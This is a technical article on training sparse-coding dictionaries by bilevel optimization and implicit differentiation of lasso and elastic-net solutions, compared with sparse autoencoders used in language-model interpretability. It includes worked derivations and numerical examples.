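# Training dictionaries through exact sparse codes: bilevel optimization compared with learned encoders

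## Sparse codes, dictionaries and the ways to train them

Dictionary learning methods, used in signal processing and machine learning, describe each data vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a larger, learned collection. The collection is called the dictionary, its members are atoms, and the weights for one data vector form its sparse code, so called because most of them are zero. Engineers and neuroscientists developed these methods on images and sound. Since 2023, researchers have also used them in interpretability, the study of what the internal activity of a neural network represents. Interpretability researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that predict the code in a single pass. The older alternative is to solve an optimization problem for every input. Bilevel training, the most thorough version of this approach, also computes the dictionary's gradient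 by differentiating through the solution. This takes more computation, and researchers disagree about whether the resulting features represent the network more accurately.

### Superposition and the case for sparse codes

At every layer, a language model turns each piece of text into a vector of activations, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long. A single entry rarely tracks one recognizable concept. A common explanation is superposition: there are more concepts than dimensions, each concept has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an image model, where adding the activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball gives roughly the activations for a picture of both.

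Suppose an activation vector $x$ of length $m$ is roughly $Dz$, where the $p$ columns of $D$ are concept directions and $z$ records how strongly each concept is present. If $p$ is larger than $m$, infinitely many $z$ give the same $x$. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that concepts can therefore combine linearly even though no linear readout can separate them.

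If $z$ is sparse, with only $k$ of the $p$ concepts present at once, and the directions are suitably random, compressed sensing (the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) guarantees that a nonlinear method can find $z$ once $m$ is of the order of $k\log(p/k)$. For a million concepts with 100 present at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout about 20,000. A typical transformer layer has 4,096. Both estimates are only orders of magnitude, because they were calculated with the unknown constants in the bounds set to one. The guarantee also assumes that $D$ is known, but interpretability researchers have to find $D$ and the codes together from activations alone.

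### The lasso and the elastic net

The data vector is $x \in \mathbb{R}^m$, the dictionary is $D \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times p}$, whose columns $d_1, \dots, d_p$ are called atoms, and the code is $z \in \mathbb{R}^p$. The support of $z$ is the set of atoms with non-zero weight. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions ($p > m$) is overcomplete.

The most literal way to ask for a sparse code is to seek the best reconstruction of $x$ that uses at most $k$ atoms. That problem is NP-hard, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, and several codes may do equally well even when the dictionary is fixed. The lasso replaces the count of active atoms with the sum of absolute weights:

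$$z^*(x,D) = \arg\min_{z}\ \tfrac12\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\|z\|_1 .$$

For a fixed dictionary this problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Exact inference is a practical aim only where the problem is convex. Klindt and colleagues write down the lasso but describe sparse inference as non-convex and NP-hard, which is true when the penalty counts active atoms but not for the lasso. A larger $\lambda_1$ generally gives fewer active atoms, but Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009) note in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* that no direct formula links its value to the number of non-zero weights, so in practice it has to be tuned.

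The lasso can still have more than one solution. If two atoms are identical, any split of the weight between them costs the same. The elastic net removes the tie with a small squared penalty:

$$z^*(x,D) = \arg\min_{z}\ \tfrac12\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\|z\|_1 + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\|z\|_2^2 .$$

With $\lambda_2 > 0$, the two identical atoms share the weight equally. More generally, the solution is unique and Lipschitz in both $x$ and $D$, so a small change in either moves the code by at most a fixed multiple of that change, and the multiple depends on $\lambda_2$. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2010), in *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning*, chose the elastic net mainly for this stability. They add that instability is not necessarily a problem when reconstruction is the only goal, but that stability mattered in some of their experiments on other tasks.

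When training also adjusts the dictionary, the atoms' length must be limited. Multiplying an atom by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves the reconstruction unchanged but reduces that atom's share of the $\ell_1$ penalty tenfold. Without a constraint, training could therefore drive the penalty towards zero by lengthening the atoms, without making the codes any sparser. The usual remedy is to require $\|d_j\|_2 \le 1$ for every atom, or to fix each length at exactly one.

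### Solving for a code: ISTA and FISTA

The lasso has no closed-form solution for a general dictionary, so a solver has to approach it step by step. The simplest is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which usually starts from $z^{(0)} = 0$ and repeats

$$z^{(t+1)} = S_{\lambda_1/L}\!\left(z^{(t)} - \tfrac1L D^\top\big(Dz^{(t)} - x\big)\right), \qquad S_\theta(u)_i = \operatorname{sign}(u_i)\max(|u_i| - \theta,\, 0).$$

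Here $L$ is at least the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$, which keeps the steps short enough to converge. Each step first moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error in reconstructing $x$. The soft threshold $S$ then moves every weight towards zero by $\lambda_1/L$ and sets any that would cross zero to exactly zero. This thresholding gives the code a definite support.

Suppose the dictionary has one unit-length atom $d$, with $x = 3d$, $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $L = 1$. The first gradient step moves the weight from 0 to 3, and the threshold reduces it to 2. The next step moves it to 3 and back to 2 again, so the process has converged. Exact inference, which solves the chosen lasso problem exactly, therefore gives a code of 2, although the weight that generated the data was 3. The penalty causes this shrinkage, so a better solver would not remove it. Klindt and colleagues identify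 it with the "feature suppression" that researchers later observed in SAEs.

With many atoms, the product $D^\top D z$ in the step makes them compete. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, call this explaining away and give the example of two nearly identical edge filters and an image edge that fits the first slightly better. The solver turns on the first filter, which leaves little error for the second to explain, so the second stays off.

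ISTA is simple but slow: after $t$ steps its objective can exceed the optimum by an amount that shrinks only as $1/t$. FISTA, the "fast" version that Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, introduced, improves the rate to $1/t^2$ at almost no extra cost per step. It applies the same gradient-and-threshold operation at a point slightly ahead of the latest code, extrapolated from the last two:

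$$y^{(t+1)} = z^{(t)} + \frac{a_t - 1}{a_{t+1}}\big(z^{(t)} - z^{(t-1)}\big), \qquad a_{t+1} = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4a_t^2}}{2}, \quad a_1 = 1 .$$

In one of their image-deblurring tests FISTA reached an objective of 0.240 after 100 steps, while ISTA was still at 0.245 after 1,000.

Other solvers find the same lasso solution, and which is fastest depends on the dictionary. Gregor and LeCun favoured coordinate descent, which updates one carefully chosen weight at a time. Mairal and colleagues found that such methods become much slower when atoms are highly correlated, as learned atoms generally are, so they used LARS, which traces the solution as $\lambda_1$ varies.

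### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE replaces the solver with a trained function. Its encoder and decoder are

$$z = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_d ,$$

and training adjusts $W_e$, $D$ and the two bias vectors together so that $\hat{x}$ comes close to $x$. The main variants differ in the activation function $\sigma$, applied to $u = W_e x + b_e$:

- ReLU: $\sigma(u)_i = \max(u_i, 0)$, with an $\ell_1$ penalty on $z$ in the training loss to make zeros common.
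- TopK: $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest entries of $u$ and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU: $\sigma(u)_i = u_i$ where $u_i$ exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$, and zero elsewhere, so the threshold does not shrink the surviving weights.

The same template covers some closely related methods. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lets the decoder's target be a different representation from the encoder's input, such as the activations of another layer.

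If the code's coefficients must be nonnegative, the first ISTA step from zero is $\operatorname{ReLU}\big(\tfrac1L D^\top x - \tfrac{\lambda_1}{L}\big)$, which is a ReLU encoder with particular weights and biases. An SAE learns those parameters freely, but it has no counterpart to the later ISTA steps, in which active atoms suppress their near-duplicates. Its code may therefore be worse than the best available for the same dictionary, a shortfall known as the amortization gap.

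### One bilevel problem and four ways to train

The training methods are easiest to compare against a single general statement:

$$\min_{D \in \mathcal{C},\, W}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}\big(z^*(x,D),\, D,\, W;\, x,\, y\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad z^*(x,D) = \arg\min_{z}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}(z;\, x,\, D).$$

The inner loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ defines the code for one input and is usually the lasso or elastic-net objective. The outer loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ evaluates the dictionary over the whole data set. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the dictionaries that satisfy the length limit, $y$ is a label if there is one, and $W$ holds any further parameters, such as those of a classifier. The problem is bilevel because any change to $D$ in the outer problem changes the solution of the inner one.

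Two choices of outer loss are common. *Understanding approximate and unrolled dictionary learning for pattern recovery* (Malézieux, Moreau and Kowalski, 2021) formulates ordinary dictionary learning with the same function as the inner and outer loss. In task-driven learning, the approach of Mairal and colleagues, minimizing the inner loss still produces a sparse reconstruction, but the outer loss measures how well a classifier or regression model predicts $y$ from the code.

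**Alternating minimization** solves for the codes with the dictionary fixed, then improves the dictionary with the codes fixed, and repeats. The dictionary update does not account for how the codes would change with $D$. Whether this omission is harmful depends on the outer loss.

**Implicit differentiation** accounts for that movement. A converged code satisfies the optimality conditions of the inner problem, and differentiating those conditions gives the code's response to a small change in $D$. The method needs only the final code, regardless of the solver or the number of steps, but that code must be close to converged because the conditions hold only at the solution.

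**Unrolling** runs a fixed number of ISTA or FISTA steps, treats them as the layers of a network, and backpropagates through them. In the version that Malézieux and colleagues study, the weights of every layer are functions of $D$, so training can change only the dictionary. Backpropagation gives the correct gradient for the truncated computation, but this may not be close to the gradient at the true solution.

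SAEs **train an encoder jointly** with the dictionary $D$. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, describe the encoder and decoder as mirroring the inner and outer levels of the bilevel problem. The parallel is useful but loose, because the encoder's output need not minimize an inner loss for the current $D$. In a standard SAE, the code depends on $W_e$ and $b_e$, not on $D$.

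| Route | Code during training | How the dictionary's gradient treats the code | Code after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating minimization | Solver, at or near convergence | As a constant | Solver |
| Implicit differentiation | Solver, at convergence | As a function of $D$, through the optimality conditions | Solver |
| Unrolling | Fixed number of solver steps | As a function of $D$, through every step | The same steps, or a full solver |
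| Joint encoder (SAE) | One forward pass | As a constant; the encoder has its own gradient | One forward pass |

Researchers can choose what goes in the last column. For example, they can train an SAE, discard its encoder and run FISTA on its dictionary, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues do to find out whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault. A comparison between "sparse coding" and "SAEs" can therefore be about how the dictionary was learned, how the codes were computed, or both.

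### Per-sample methods that are not exact

Much of the evidence concerns per-sample inference, which is any procedure that works out the code for each input separately. Only part of it concerns exact inference, which solves a convex inner problem to numerical convergence. Gregor and LeCun note that FISTA may need several dozen steps to produce an accurate code, so stopping after a few steps is per-sample inference but not exact inference.

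Greedy methods such as matching pursuit add one atom at a time, choosing the one that best fits what is left of the signal. They target the version of the problem that measures sparsity by the number of atoms used, and an early bad choice can persist. Variational methods fit a probability distribution over possible codes for each input. Because the researcher chooses the family of distributions in advance, even a fully converged run generally gives an approximation. Both kinds of method may work very well, but good results from either are evidence for iterative inference in general and only indirect evidence about bilevel training, because implicit differentiation relies on the optimality conditions of the exact solution.

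### From natural images to language models

Modern work on sparse coding began in 1996, when Olshausen and Field published *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* in *Nature*. They trained a sparse code on natural images and obtained atoms that were localized, oriented, and selective for structure at a particular scale, like the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex. Their 1997 paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined the overcomplete case, where atoms overlap and the code is no longer a linear function of the input.

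Early training algorithms went through the whole data set at every iteration. The online method of Mairal and colleagues draws one sample $x$ at a time (or a small batch), solves the lasso for its code $z$, and updates two running sums, $\sum zz^\top$ and $\sum xz^\top$. These sums are enough to find the best dictionary for all the codes so far, so the method can discard the individual samples. It never recomputes old codes, even though the dictionary has changed since. Mairal and colleagues still proved that it converges to a stationary point of the true objective, and they used it to learn a dictionary from a 12-megapixel photograph.

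Trained encoders were introduced at about the same time, to save computation. LeCun (2010) describes an early scheme called predictive sparse decomposition. The encoder produces an initial code, and an optimizer refines it. Training then updates the decoder to reduce the reconstruction error, and the encoder to bring its output closer to the refined code. An SAE also trains an encoder and a decoder, but omits the refinement step.

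In the same year, Gregor and LeCun introduced learned ISTA (LISTA), which is structured like a few steps of ISTA but learns its matrices by imitating the optimal codes for a fixed dictionary. On image patches with a dictionary of 100 atoms, FISTA needed 18 steps to match the accuracy of one LISTA step. With 400 atoms, it needed 35. They explained that LISTA has to do well only on inputs like those in its training set, while ISTA works for any input. The same trade-off appears when researchers test SAEs on unfamiliar combinations of concepts.

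Sparse coding was applied to language before SAEs were. In a 2015 study of word vectors by Faruqui and colleagues, described by Klindt and colleagues, people had to pick the odd word out of a group drawn from one dimension. They succeeded 57% of the time with the raw vectors and 71% with sparse codes. By 2021, Yun and colleagues had applied sparse coding to the language model BERT. SAEs began to take over in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues trained them on a small transformer, and others soon applied them to large models. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs as the standard tool for extracting concepts from the activations of large models, and gives the usual reason that sparse coding needs a separate optimization for every activation.

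### Three meanings of "faithful"

One method can be more faithful than another in at least three senses, and it may be so in one but not the others.

The strictest criterion is recovery of the true features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish finding the right code when the dictionary is known from finding the dictionary itself. Finding the right code requires that no two sparse codes produce the same activation vector. Two codes with $k$ active atoms each differ in at most $2k$ places, so it is enough that $D$ maps no non-zero vector with $2k$ or fewer non-zero entries to zero. The order of the atoms and the scale of the weights remain arbitrary, and measures of recovery have to allow for this. The mean correlation coefficient, for example, equals one when the recovered features match the true ones up to reordering and rescaling. Measuring recovery requires knowing the true features,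 which in practice means using simulated data. For real networks, Klindt and colleagues propose human interpretability as a proxy, on the plausible assumption that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them.

A second meaning is prediction of known concepts. The researcher trains a simple classifier on the codes and checks whether it can predict, for example, the profession described in a biography. This test works on real activations, and raw activations provide a natural baseline. But it is a much weaker test than recovery. In an example from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, one feature always occurs with a second during training, so a classifier meant to detect the first can score well by tracking the second. The error shows only when the first feature appears without the second. Predicting the concept from a single coordinate of the code is a more demanding test, because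 a classifier with access to many coordinates can combine them to reconstruct the concept.

The third meaning concerns selective intervention, in which a researcher adds a multiple of one atom to the activation vector, lets the network continue, and checks whether the intended behaviour changes while everything else stays the same. The dictionary alone determines the direction added, whereas the code computed from an activation depends on the encoder or solver. In an SAE, the encoder and dictionary have separate parameters, so a feature might detect a concept well but steer it badly.

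Suppose atom $j$ is already active in an exact lasso code and we add $\delta d_j$ to $x$. Raising $z_j$ by $\delta$ leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, so the optimality conditions still hold as long as $z_j$ keeps its sign, and the new code differs from the old one only in that coordinate. The elastic net satisfies this property approximately when $\lambda_2$ is small. An SAE encoder does not guarantee it, because $W_e d_j$ generally has non-zero entries for other features too. The property applies only to the code at the layer where the change is made, and later layers may still respond to the altered activations in ways unrelated to the concept.

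## Differentiating the solution of a lasso problem

Training a dictionary by implicit differentiation requires the derivative of the code with respect to the dictionary. This derivative exists for almost every input and is easy to compute, even though the $\ell_1$ penalty has a corner at zero, where most weights of a sparse code sit. A small enough change in the dictionary normally leaves the support and the signs of the weights unchanged, and once these are known, the lasso becomes a linear system. Mairal and colleagues derived a training gradient from this fact and proved that it is correct on average over the data, even though it can fail for individual inputs.

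### From optimality conditions to a gradient

Let $z$ be the exact elastic-net code of $x$, and let $r = x - Dz$ be the residual, the part of $x$ that the code leaves unexplained. A code is optimal if and only if every atom satisfies

$$d_j^\top r - \lambda_2 z_j = \lambda_1 \operatorname{sign}(z_j) \ \text{ if } z_j \neq 0, \qquad |d_j^\top r| \le \lambda_1 \ \text{ if } z_j = 0 .$$

In the lasso case ($\lambda_2 = 0$), the inner products of the active atoms with the residual all have the same absolute value, and no inactive atom has an inner product with a larger absolute value.

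Let $\Lambda$ be the support, $D_\Lambda$ the matrix of active atoms and $s_\Lambda$ the vector of their signs. The equations for the active atoms form a linear system with the solution

$$z_\Lambda = \big(D_\Lambda^\top D_\Lambda + \lambda_2 I\big)^{-1}\big(D_\Lambda^\top x - \lambda_1 s_\Lambda\big).$$

This formula cannot replace a solver because it requires $\Lambda$ and $s_\Lambda$. Finding them is the hard part, but both are known once a solver has converged.

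Now change the active atoms by a small matrix $E$, keeping the support and signs fixed. Differentiating both sides of the linear system gives the resulting change in the code, $dz_\Lambda$:

$$\big(D_\Lambda^\top D_\Lambda + \lambda_2 I\big)\, dz_\Lambda = E^\top r - D_\Lambda^\top E z_\Lambda .$$

The term $E^\top r$ is the change in the atoms' inner products with the old residual. The other term arises because the old weights produce a different reconstruction with the new atoms, and the new weights must compensate for that difference.

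Training does not need $dz_\Lambda$ for every possible $E$. It needs only the effect on the outer loss, which is $g^\top dz_\Lambda$, where $g$ is the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ with respect to the active weights. So it is enough to solve one linear system for an adjoint vector $\beta$, which has one entry per atom:

$$\beta_\Lambda = \big(D_\Lambda^\top D_\Lambda + \lambda_2 I\big)^{-1} g, \qquad \beta_j = 0 \ \text{ for } j \notin \Lambda .$$

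Because the matrix is symmetric, $g^\top dz_\Lambda = \beta_\Lambda^\top\big(E^\top r - D_\Lambda^\top E z_\Lambda\big)$. Collecting the coefficient of each entry of $E$ gives the gradient:

$$\nabla_D \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = -D\beta z^\top + (x - Dz)\beta^\top .$$

This is the formula in Proposition 1 of Mairal and colleagues, written for a single input. It assumes that the outer loss depends on $D$ only through the code. If the loss also depends on $D$ directly, the gradient includes its partial derivative with respect to $D$ as an additional term.

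Using the adjoint vector $\beta$ avoids computing the derivative of every active weight with respect to every entry of every active atom. With 100 active atoms in 4,096 dimensions, there would be about 41 million of these derivatives, whereas finding $\beta$ requires solving one linear system with 100 unknowns. The same vector gives $D\beta$, the gradient with respect to the input, so a sparse coding step can follow other trainable layers. Mairal and colleagues use this to learn a linear transformation of the data together with the dictionary.

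### A two-atom example

Take the atoms $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the input $x = (1, 0.5)$, and penalties $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0$. The inner product of the two atoms is 0.6, and each atom has an inner product of 1 with $x$. If both atoms are active with positive weights, the closed form gives

$$z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5625 \\ 0.5625 \end{pmatrix}.$$

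Both weights are positive. The reconstruction is $(0.9, 0.45)$ and the residual is $(0.1, 0.05)$. The residual's inner product with each atom is exactly 0.1, so the optimality conditions hold.

Suppose the outer loss is $\tfrac12(z_1 - 1)^2$, which rewards a first weight close to 1. Its gradient with respect to the code is $g = (-0.4375, 0)$, and the adjoint vector is

$$\beta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} -0.4375 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} -0.684 \\ 0.410 \end{pmatrix}.$$

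The second entry is not zero, although the loss ignores the second weight. The atoms overlap, so a change that affects $z_2$ also affects $z_1$.

With $D\beta \approx (-0.438, 0.328)$, the formula gives a gradient of about $(0.178, -0.219)$ for the first atom and $(0.287, -0.164)$ for the second. A descent step moves each atom against its gradient, which tilts $d_1$ towards $x$ and turns $d_2$ away from $d_1$, so the second atom accounts for less of what the first could represent. The step also shortens both atoms slightly, since a shorter atom needs a larger weight to make the same contribution. This shortening disappears if training fixes every atom's length at one.

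A finite difference confirms the result. Changing $d_1$ from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.001)$ and solving the lasso again raises $z_1$ from 0.5625 to 0.5630. The outer loss falls from 0.0957031 to 0.0954843. Dividing the difference by 0.001 gives $-0.2188$, in agreement with the second entry of the first atom's gradient. (The new atom is longer than one by less than a millionth. In training, a projection after each step enforces the length limit.)

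### Where the derivative fails

The derivation assumed that the support does not change. To see what happens when it does, keep the same two atoms and let the input be $x = (1, t)$. While $t$ is small, only the first atom is active. Its weight is 0.9 and the residual is $(0.1, t)$. The second atom's inner product with the residual is $0.06 + 0.8t$, which reaches the limit of 0.1 at $t = 0.05$. From there on both atoms are active (until $t = 1.25$, where the first drops out), and the closed form gives

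$$z_1 = 0.9375 - 0.75t, \qquad z_2 = 1.25\,(t - 0.05).$$

The code is continuous at $t = 0.05$, where both formulas give $(0.9, 0)$, but it has a different derivative on each side. The slope of the first weight jumps from 0 to $-0.75$, and that of the second from 0 to $1.25$. Such a point is called a kink.

The same happens when the dictionary changes and the input is fixed. At $x = (1, 0.05)$, turning $d_2$ slightly towards $d_1$ makes its weight nonzero, while turning it slightly the other way leaves the weight at zero. Adding the elastic net's squared penalty does not remove the kinks, because weights still change between exactly zero and nonzero.

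### Why the average loss is smooth

Mairal and colleagues show that the expected outer loss is differentiable in $D$ despite the kinks, which would be a serious problem if training data often landed on them. Its gradient is the average of the formula above. These results assume that the data have a continuous density on a bounded region, that the outer loss is twice continuously differentiable in the code, and that $\lambda_2$ is positive.

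The proof shows that inputs near a kink have a negligible effect on the derivative. When the dictionary changes by a small amount $\varepsilon$, an input's support can change only if one of its non-zero weights is within about $\varepsilon$ of zero, or if an inactive atom is within about $\varepsilon$ of the limit $\lambda_1$. If the inputs have a continuous density, the total probability of such inputs is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Their codes move by at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, because elastic-net codes are Lipschitz. Their total error is therefore of order $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible in a derivative. All other inputs follow the closed form.

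The two-atom example shows how averaging can remove a corner. Suppose a change in the dictionary moves the point where atom 2 enters from 0.05 to $c$, leaving the slope at 1.25. For fixed $t$, the weight $1.25\max(t - c, 0)$ has a corner at $c = t$. If $t$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight is $0.625(1 - c)^2$, which has no corner.

Averaging the loss derivatives at individual inputs gives the derivative of the average loss only because the lasso code is continuous. A lasso weight starts from zero when it becomes active, so this average misses no contribution from inputs at the boundary. A JumpReLU feature jumps from zero to its threshold value when it switches on, so moving the threshold changes the average loss by an amount that the derivatives at individual inputs miss completely.

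The result has two limits. A finite training set has no density, so its average loss has a kink at every dictionary that puts some training input exactly on a boundary. Mairal and colleagues treat pixel values as continuous, as is customary in image processing, although cameras round them. Differentiability also does not guarantee that stochastic gradient descent converges. The standard convergence proof for non-convex problems assumes a three-times differentiable loss, and Mairal and colleagues rely on the method working well in practice.

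### Nearly parallel atoms and the squared penalty

Even away from the kinks, the gradient can be too large to be useful. The adjoint vector depends on the inverse of $D_\Lambda^\top D_\Lambda + \lambda_2 I$, which is nearly singular when $\lambda_2 = 0$ and two active atoms point in almost the same direction. The table gives $\beta$ for two unit-length active atoms when the outer gradient is $g = (1, 0)$.

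| Inner product of the atoms | $\lambda_2$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.56 | −0.94 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 50.3 | −49.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 25.3 | −24.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 4.78 | −4.31 |

The large values in the second row are correct derivatives. Two atoms with an inner product of 0.99 are both active with positive weights only if the amounts by which their inner products with $x$ exceed $\lambda_1$ differ by no more than about 1%. As $x$ crosses this narrow band, all the weight moves from one atom to the other, so the code changes very fast. The derivative therefore predicts the code only over a tiny distance, and a gradient step of ordinary size will overshoot. The dictionary gradient has the same problem. It contains the term $r\beta^\top$, and the residual $r$ cannot be arbitrarily small, because with $\lambda_2 = 0$ and atoms of norm at most one, the residual of a non-zero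 code has norm at least $\lambda_1$.

If the atoms are identical, the matrix has no inverse and there is no derivative to compute.

A positive $\lambda_2$ prevents both problems. It raises every eigenvalue of the matrix to at least $\lambda_2$, so the norm of $\beta$ is at most $\|g\|/\lambda_2$. It also makes the code unique and Lipschitz, but somewhat less sparse. In the two-atom example, the input $x = (1, 0)$ equals the first atom, and the lasso uses only that atom to represent it. With $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the squared penalty shrinks the first weight further and leaves a larger residual. The second atom then enters at $t \approx -0.011$ rather than at $0.05$, so the elastic net uses both atoms to represent $x$.

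In practice, the theoretical requirement that $\lambda_2$ be positive is often unnecessary. Mairal and colleagues set it to zero in most of their experiments with satisfactory results. The exception was compressed sensing, where the algorithm converged only with a small positive value. In the conference slides *Backpropagation Rules for Sparse Coding*, Mairal (2012) advises trying $\lambda_2 = 0$ first and using a positive value if training diverges. This is reasonable advice for dictionaries of a few hundred atoms like theirs, but the case for a positive $\lambda_2$ is stronger for much larger dictionaries because near-duplicate atoms have more opportunities to arise.

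### Atoms that receive no gradient

For an inactive atom, $z_j$ and $\beta_j$ are both zero, so its column of the gradient is also zero. That input therefore contributes nothing to the atom's update, even if a small change to the atom might be useful.

Suppose $x = (1, 0.04)$ in the two-atom example, so that only the first atom is active, and let the outer loss be $\tfrac12(z_2 - 1)^2$. The loss is 0.5 because $z_2 = 0$. It does not depend on $z_1$, the only active weight, so $g$, $\beta$ and the whole dictionary gradient are zero. Yet turning $d_2$ more than about ten degrees towards $d_1$ would make the second atom active and start to reduce the loss.

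This is consistent with the result on the expected loss, because other inputs may activate the second atom, and the average gradient then correctly accounts for the effect of moving it. But if no input in the data activates an atom, its gradient is exactly zero, and it can become active again only if changes in other atoms leave a residual that it matches well enough. Exact inference therefore does not by itself prevent dead atoms, because the gradient depends on the atoms currently in use and contains no information about which unused atom would be worth activating.

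### Smoothing the penalty

Before the work of Mairal and colleagues, researchers usually avoided the kink by replacing the $\ell_1$ penalty with a smooth one. In *Differentiable Sparse Coding* (2008), Bradley and Bagnell objected that $\ell_1$ codes are unstable, in that an arbitrarily small change in the input can select a completely different set of weights. Such a jump can happen only where the lasso has more than one solution. Elsewhere the code is continuous, although nearly parallel atoms can make it change fast enough to resemble a jump in practice.

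Their alternative is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the weights are from a fixed vector of small positive values $p$:

$$\lambda \sum_j \Big( z_j \log\frac{z_j}{p_j} - z_j + p_j \Big), \qquad z_j > 0 .$$

To allow negative contributions, they add the negative of every atom to the dictionary. With the squared reconstruction error used here, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives $z_j = p_j \exp(d_j^\top r/\lambda)$. An exponential is never zero, so every atom has some weight in every code. The support therefore never changes, and the solution has no kinks.

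The implicit derivative then involves the matrix $D^\top D + \operatorname{diag}(\lambda/z_j)$ over all atoms. It behaves like a smoothed version of the lasso rule. The lasso rule removes inactive atoms from the calculation, while the smooth rule keeps them but limits how much they respond to changes in the dictionary. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the added diagonal term is only 0.1 for an atom of weight $z_j = 1$, which responds freely, but 100 for an atom of weight 0.001, which hardly responds at all. An unused atom therefore still gets a gradient, though usually a tiny one.

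Bradley and Bagnell measured the gain in stability on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changed the $\ell_1$ codes by 28.5% of their size and the smooth codes by 16.4%. Shifting the image by one pixel changed them by 121% and 67%, respectively. They compared against a plain $\ell_1$ penalty, so their results don't show how much of the gain a small $\lambda_2$ would have brought.

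They argued that exact zeros are unnecessary when the code is only an input to a classifier, because a few large weights among many tiny ones work just as well. Interpretability researchers have more reason to want exact zeros, because they use the support as the list of concepts present in an activation. With a smooth penalty, they would have to choose a cut-off below which a weight counts as zero, and the list would depend on that choice.

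Another popular replacement is $\sqrt{z^2 + \epsilon^2}$, which follows $|z|$ closely except near zero. For example, if a single unit-length atom has an inner product of 0.05 with $x$ and $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, the lasso gives it a weight of exactly zero, while the smoothed penalty with $\epsilon = 0.01$ gives about 0.005. A smaller $\epsilon$ brings the weight closer to zero, but the penalty then curves more sharply at zero, which makes the problem harder to optimize.

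Peyré and Fadili, in *Learning Analysis Sparsity Priors*, used this penalty for a related bilevel problem. Their inner problem restores a noisy signal, and the penalty applies to the restored signal's inner products with the atoms. They chose it because the exact $\ell_1$ norm would have required much more complicated tools from set-valued analysis. In a test on step-shaped signals with $\epsilon = 0.001$, training matched the quality of a standard hand-designed method but was slow, which they attributed to the combination of a small $\epsilon$ and a random starting dictionary.

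*Learning ℓ1-based analysis and synthesis sparsity priors using bi-level optimization* (Chen, Pock and Bischof, 2014) extended the approach to dictionaries that build signals from codes. It rewrote the lasso in its dual form, where the $\ell_1$ penalty becomes a hard limit on inner products, and replaced that limit with a squared penalty on violations. In the original variables, the softened problem is an elastic net, because the dual of this squared penalty is $|z| + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}z^2$. The smoothing therefore keeps exact zeros in the code. It also keeps the kinks in the solution map, because the second derivative of the softened penalty jumps.

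In *Learning Sparsity-Promoting Regularizers using Bilevel Optimization*, Ghosh, McCann and colleagues (2022) count the smooth approximation as a drawback of the earlier work. They keep the exact $\ell_1$ penalty in the signal-restoration problem and differentiate a closed form that holds while the pattern of signs stays fixed, much as Mairal and colleagues do for codes. They call their method heuristic and acknowledge that gradient descent on a nonsmooth function, though common in practice, may be a theoretical concern.

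### General software and nonsmooth theory

The lasso gradient is one case of a general procedure. *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (Blondel, Berthet and colleagues, 2021) presents a software library in which the user writes a problem's optimality conditions as an equation $F(z, \theta) = 0$, where $\theta$ denotes the parameters, here the dictionary. The library differentiates $F$ automatically and applies the implicit function theorem, which gives the derivative of the solution $z$ with respect to $\theta$ whenever $F$ is continuously differentiable near the solution and the matrix $\partial F/\partial z$ is invertible there.

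For sparse coding, a convenient condition is that one more ISTA step leaves the code where it is:

$$F(z, D) = S_{\eta\lambda_1}\!\big(z - \eta D^\top(Dz - x) - \eta\lambda_2 z\big) - z = 0 ,$$

for any step size $\eta > 0$. The soft threshold $S$ has slope 1 for active weights and slope 0 for inactive ones. Differentiating through it therefore removes the inactive atoms, and what remains is the linear system in $D_\Lambda^\top D_\Lambda + \lambda_2 I$ derived by hand above. The step size cancels. Blondel and colleagues applied the library to task-driven dictionary learning in this way, with no manual derivation.

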